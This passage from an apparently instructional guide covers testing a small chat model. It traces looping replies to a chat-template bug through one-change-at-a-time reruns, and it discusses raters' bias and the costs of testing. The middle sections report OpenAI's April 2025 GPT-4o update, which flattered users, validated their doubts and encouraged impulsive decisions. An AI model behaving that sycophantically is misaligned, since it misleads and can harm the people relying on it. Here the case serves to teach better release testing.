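| Sealed set, loops | At most 2 | 27 | Fail |
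| Sealed set, automatic checks and meaning | At least 172 of 200 | 131 | Fail |
| Live conversations | At least 16 of 20 people | Not run | Blocked |

Of the 42 replies that failed the automatic checks, only three come from the 120 conversations with one user message, while 39 come from the 80 longer ones. One possible explanation is that Pebble needs more training on long conversations.

Before training anything, the developer reruns the 80 longer conversations several times, changing one element for each run and restoring it before the next.

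| What changed | Final replies that pass the automatic checks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 of 80 |
| Decoding: sampling instead of greedy | 55 of 80 |
| Input wording: each user message lightly reworded | 43 of 80 |
| Number of turns: the last message sent alone in a new chat | 77 of 80 |
| Template: earlier replies laid out exactly as in the fine-tuning data | 76 of 80 |

Rewording makes almost no difference, so unfamiliar phrasing isn't the main problem. Sampling helps but leaves 25 failures. It commonly reduces loops without eliminating them. One model in *FOCUS & RePAIR* produced repetitive text 26.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 5.9% with sampling. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a finding that more random sampling reduces loops in reasoning models without removing their cause. If the developer had stopped after this run and switched to sampling, the fault would have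 remained.

Sending the last message alone removes nearly all the failures, so something about the history causes them. Either Pebble handles earlier turns badly, or the chat program presents them wrongly. The template run shows that the fault is in the chat program, which left out the end token after each of Pebble's earlier replies, although every reply in the fine-tuning data had one. Neither the tier tests nor the mixed-tier set could reveal this, because single messages contain no earlier replies. Comparing the harness with the chat program wouldn't have helped, because both used the same faulty code. Correcting that code is enough, so Pebble doesn't need retraining.

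The same approach has worked on real systems. When ajaxdavis removed only the extra space after the assistant's marker, a loop in the selected copy of Alpha 60M disappeared. Anthropic found the 3% drop in its coding assistant by removing lines from the hidden instructions to see what each one did.

Changing one element at a time can fail when either of two faults is enough to ruin a reply, because fixing only one doesn't improve the reply. Alpha 60M's first chat release had two faults, one in its training and one in its software. If no single change helps, the developer should try changes in pairs. If one helps only partly, the developer should keep it and repeat the other runs.

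### After a failure

The 200 opened conversations become development material, and some of the failures join the tier tests.

Of the 42 failures, the developer adds the three single messages and ten of the longer conversations. Most of the other 29 have the same cause and would mainly repeat what the ten test. The developer also tests for the cause directly, by laying out a three-turn conversation and comparing its tokens with the fine-tuning format. ajaxdavis added checks like this to the evaluation code, the chat service and the exported model, so the space can't return unnoticed in any of them.

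Anthropic recommends a similar cycle for AI agents, in which failures become test cases and tests of new abilities move into the regression suite once the system passes them reliably. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It also advises testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. For Pebble, that means pairing the new tests for repeated replies with a few in which the user says "Sorry, what was that?" and repetition is correct.

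The tier tests therefore get longer with every cycle. Two hundred new conversations go into the next sealed set, and the corrected version has to pass every layer from the beginning. The developer records that this is the second attempt.

### When the numbers and the testers disagree

Suppose the corrected version passes. On the new sealed set, 195 replies pass the automatic checks, one loops and 177 are good. Of the 20 people in the live conversations, 17 would have carried on. But six of them independently mention that Pebble keeps asking them about themselves, whatever they say.

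OpenAI faced a similar conflict in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Test results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the trial users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

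The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then announced several changes to its process.

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release. Testers' impressions can be sufficient grounds even when trial results look good.
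- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

Trial users' ratings are impressions too, but a thumbs-up usually reflects one reply, while someone who spends hours with a model can notice a pattern across many. The case became public because the testers turned out to be right, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that was fine. The case supports investigating testers' unease before release, but not cancelling a release over every complaint.

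The developer wrote a rule for this into Pebble's gate in advance. If three or more people independently report the same problem, the release waits until the developer has tested for it. The developer checks Pebble's replies and finds that 64% end by turning the conversation back to the user. No rater objected, because "How about you?" is a sensible end to almost any single reply, and the fault appears only over a whole chat.

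The developer adds a limit on such endings to the tests for longer conversations and adjusts the training data. If the count had shown nothing unusual, the developer would have asked new people to compare the model with the previous version in a blind test. If they showed no preference and didn't repeat the complaint, the developer could reasonably have released the model.

### Are hands-on impressions too biased to use?

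A developer might object that impressions come from a few people with their own tastes, who often know which version they are supposed to prefer. The evidence supports much of this objection.

In *AttuneBench* (2026), pairs of raters who read the same conversations agreed on the better reply 49% to 63% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on a separate judgement with two options. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) also found weak agreement when people rated the naturalness of tutoring conversations from 1 to 5.

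Knowing who wrote a text can change people's opinion of it. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 556 people compared pairs of passages, one by a human author and one by GPT-4, and chose which better matched a given literary style. They chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. Language models acting as judges shifted even more, from 29.8% to 64.1%. The study used literary passages, not chats, but a developer who has spent a month on a new version has at least as much reason to be biased.

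The choice of prompts also matters. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people judge a model by trying it on their own tasks. They rewrote coding problems to suit different kinds of users and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, this raised one model's share of wins against another from 3% to 77%, while neutral rewording raised it only to 6%.

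These problems are reasons to organise hands-on testing better, and there are three practical ways to do it.

**Blinding.** Each person tries the old and new versions in random order, labelled A and B. The developer doesn't sit with them or grade the chats. One person can set up a blind test. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site, built by a pseudonymous developer, that showed visitors pairs of replies without naming the models.

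Every tester completes the same three tasks before chatting freely: talk about their day, change the subject halfway through, and correct a misunderstanding. Differences between versions are then less likely to come from what people asked. Testers also chat freely because fixed tasks can't cover everything people might try.

Testers all answer the same written yes-or-no questions, such as "Did it reply to what you said?" and "Would you have carried on?" They then describe anything that bothered them and point to the message where it happened. The yes-or-no answers count towards the release decision, and the developer uses the comments to work out what to investigate.

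These precautions reduce bias, but 20 people is still a small sample. If 16 say they would have carried on, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The sealed set gives a more precise estimate, while the live chats reveal faults that nobody thought to measure.

Ignoring impressions would also be risky. In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of 51 respondents had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such models are. In August 2025, Anthropic had trouble telling early complaints about Claude from the normal variation in users' feedback, yet the complaints pointed to real faults that its tests had missed.

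### What it costs

Human labor costs more than computing at this scale. According to ajaxdavis, the GPU time for Alpha 60M's corrective training cost about $0.81, excluding setup and evaluation.

Müller and colleagues paid each rater £3.75 for a batch of ten conversations that took about 23 minutes, or roughly £9.80 an hour. At that rate, one full test of Pebble would cost about £73 before any recruitment fees.

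| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters judge 200 replies, at 15 seconds each | 2.5 hours | £24 |
| Twenty people chat and answer questions, at 15 minutes each | 5 hours | £49 |

Fifteen seconds should be enough for a rater to judge each reply. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), raters with a well-designed form needed eight seconds per judgement, and the first three raters settled 92% of tasks. Blind comparisons take longer because each person has to try two versions.

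The developer's time is probably a bigger constraint than money. Someone has to collect and clean 200 conversations for each decision, write the criteria and read the failures. In the early stages, the developer can avoid most of this work by using smaller sets. If a third of the replies are empty, 20 prompts will almost certainly show it, so there is no reason to pay people to confirm it. The full test is worth running when the developer can no longer find faults easily and is ready to let other people use the model.
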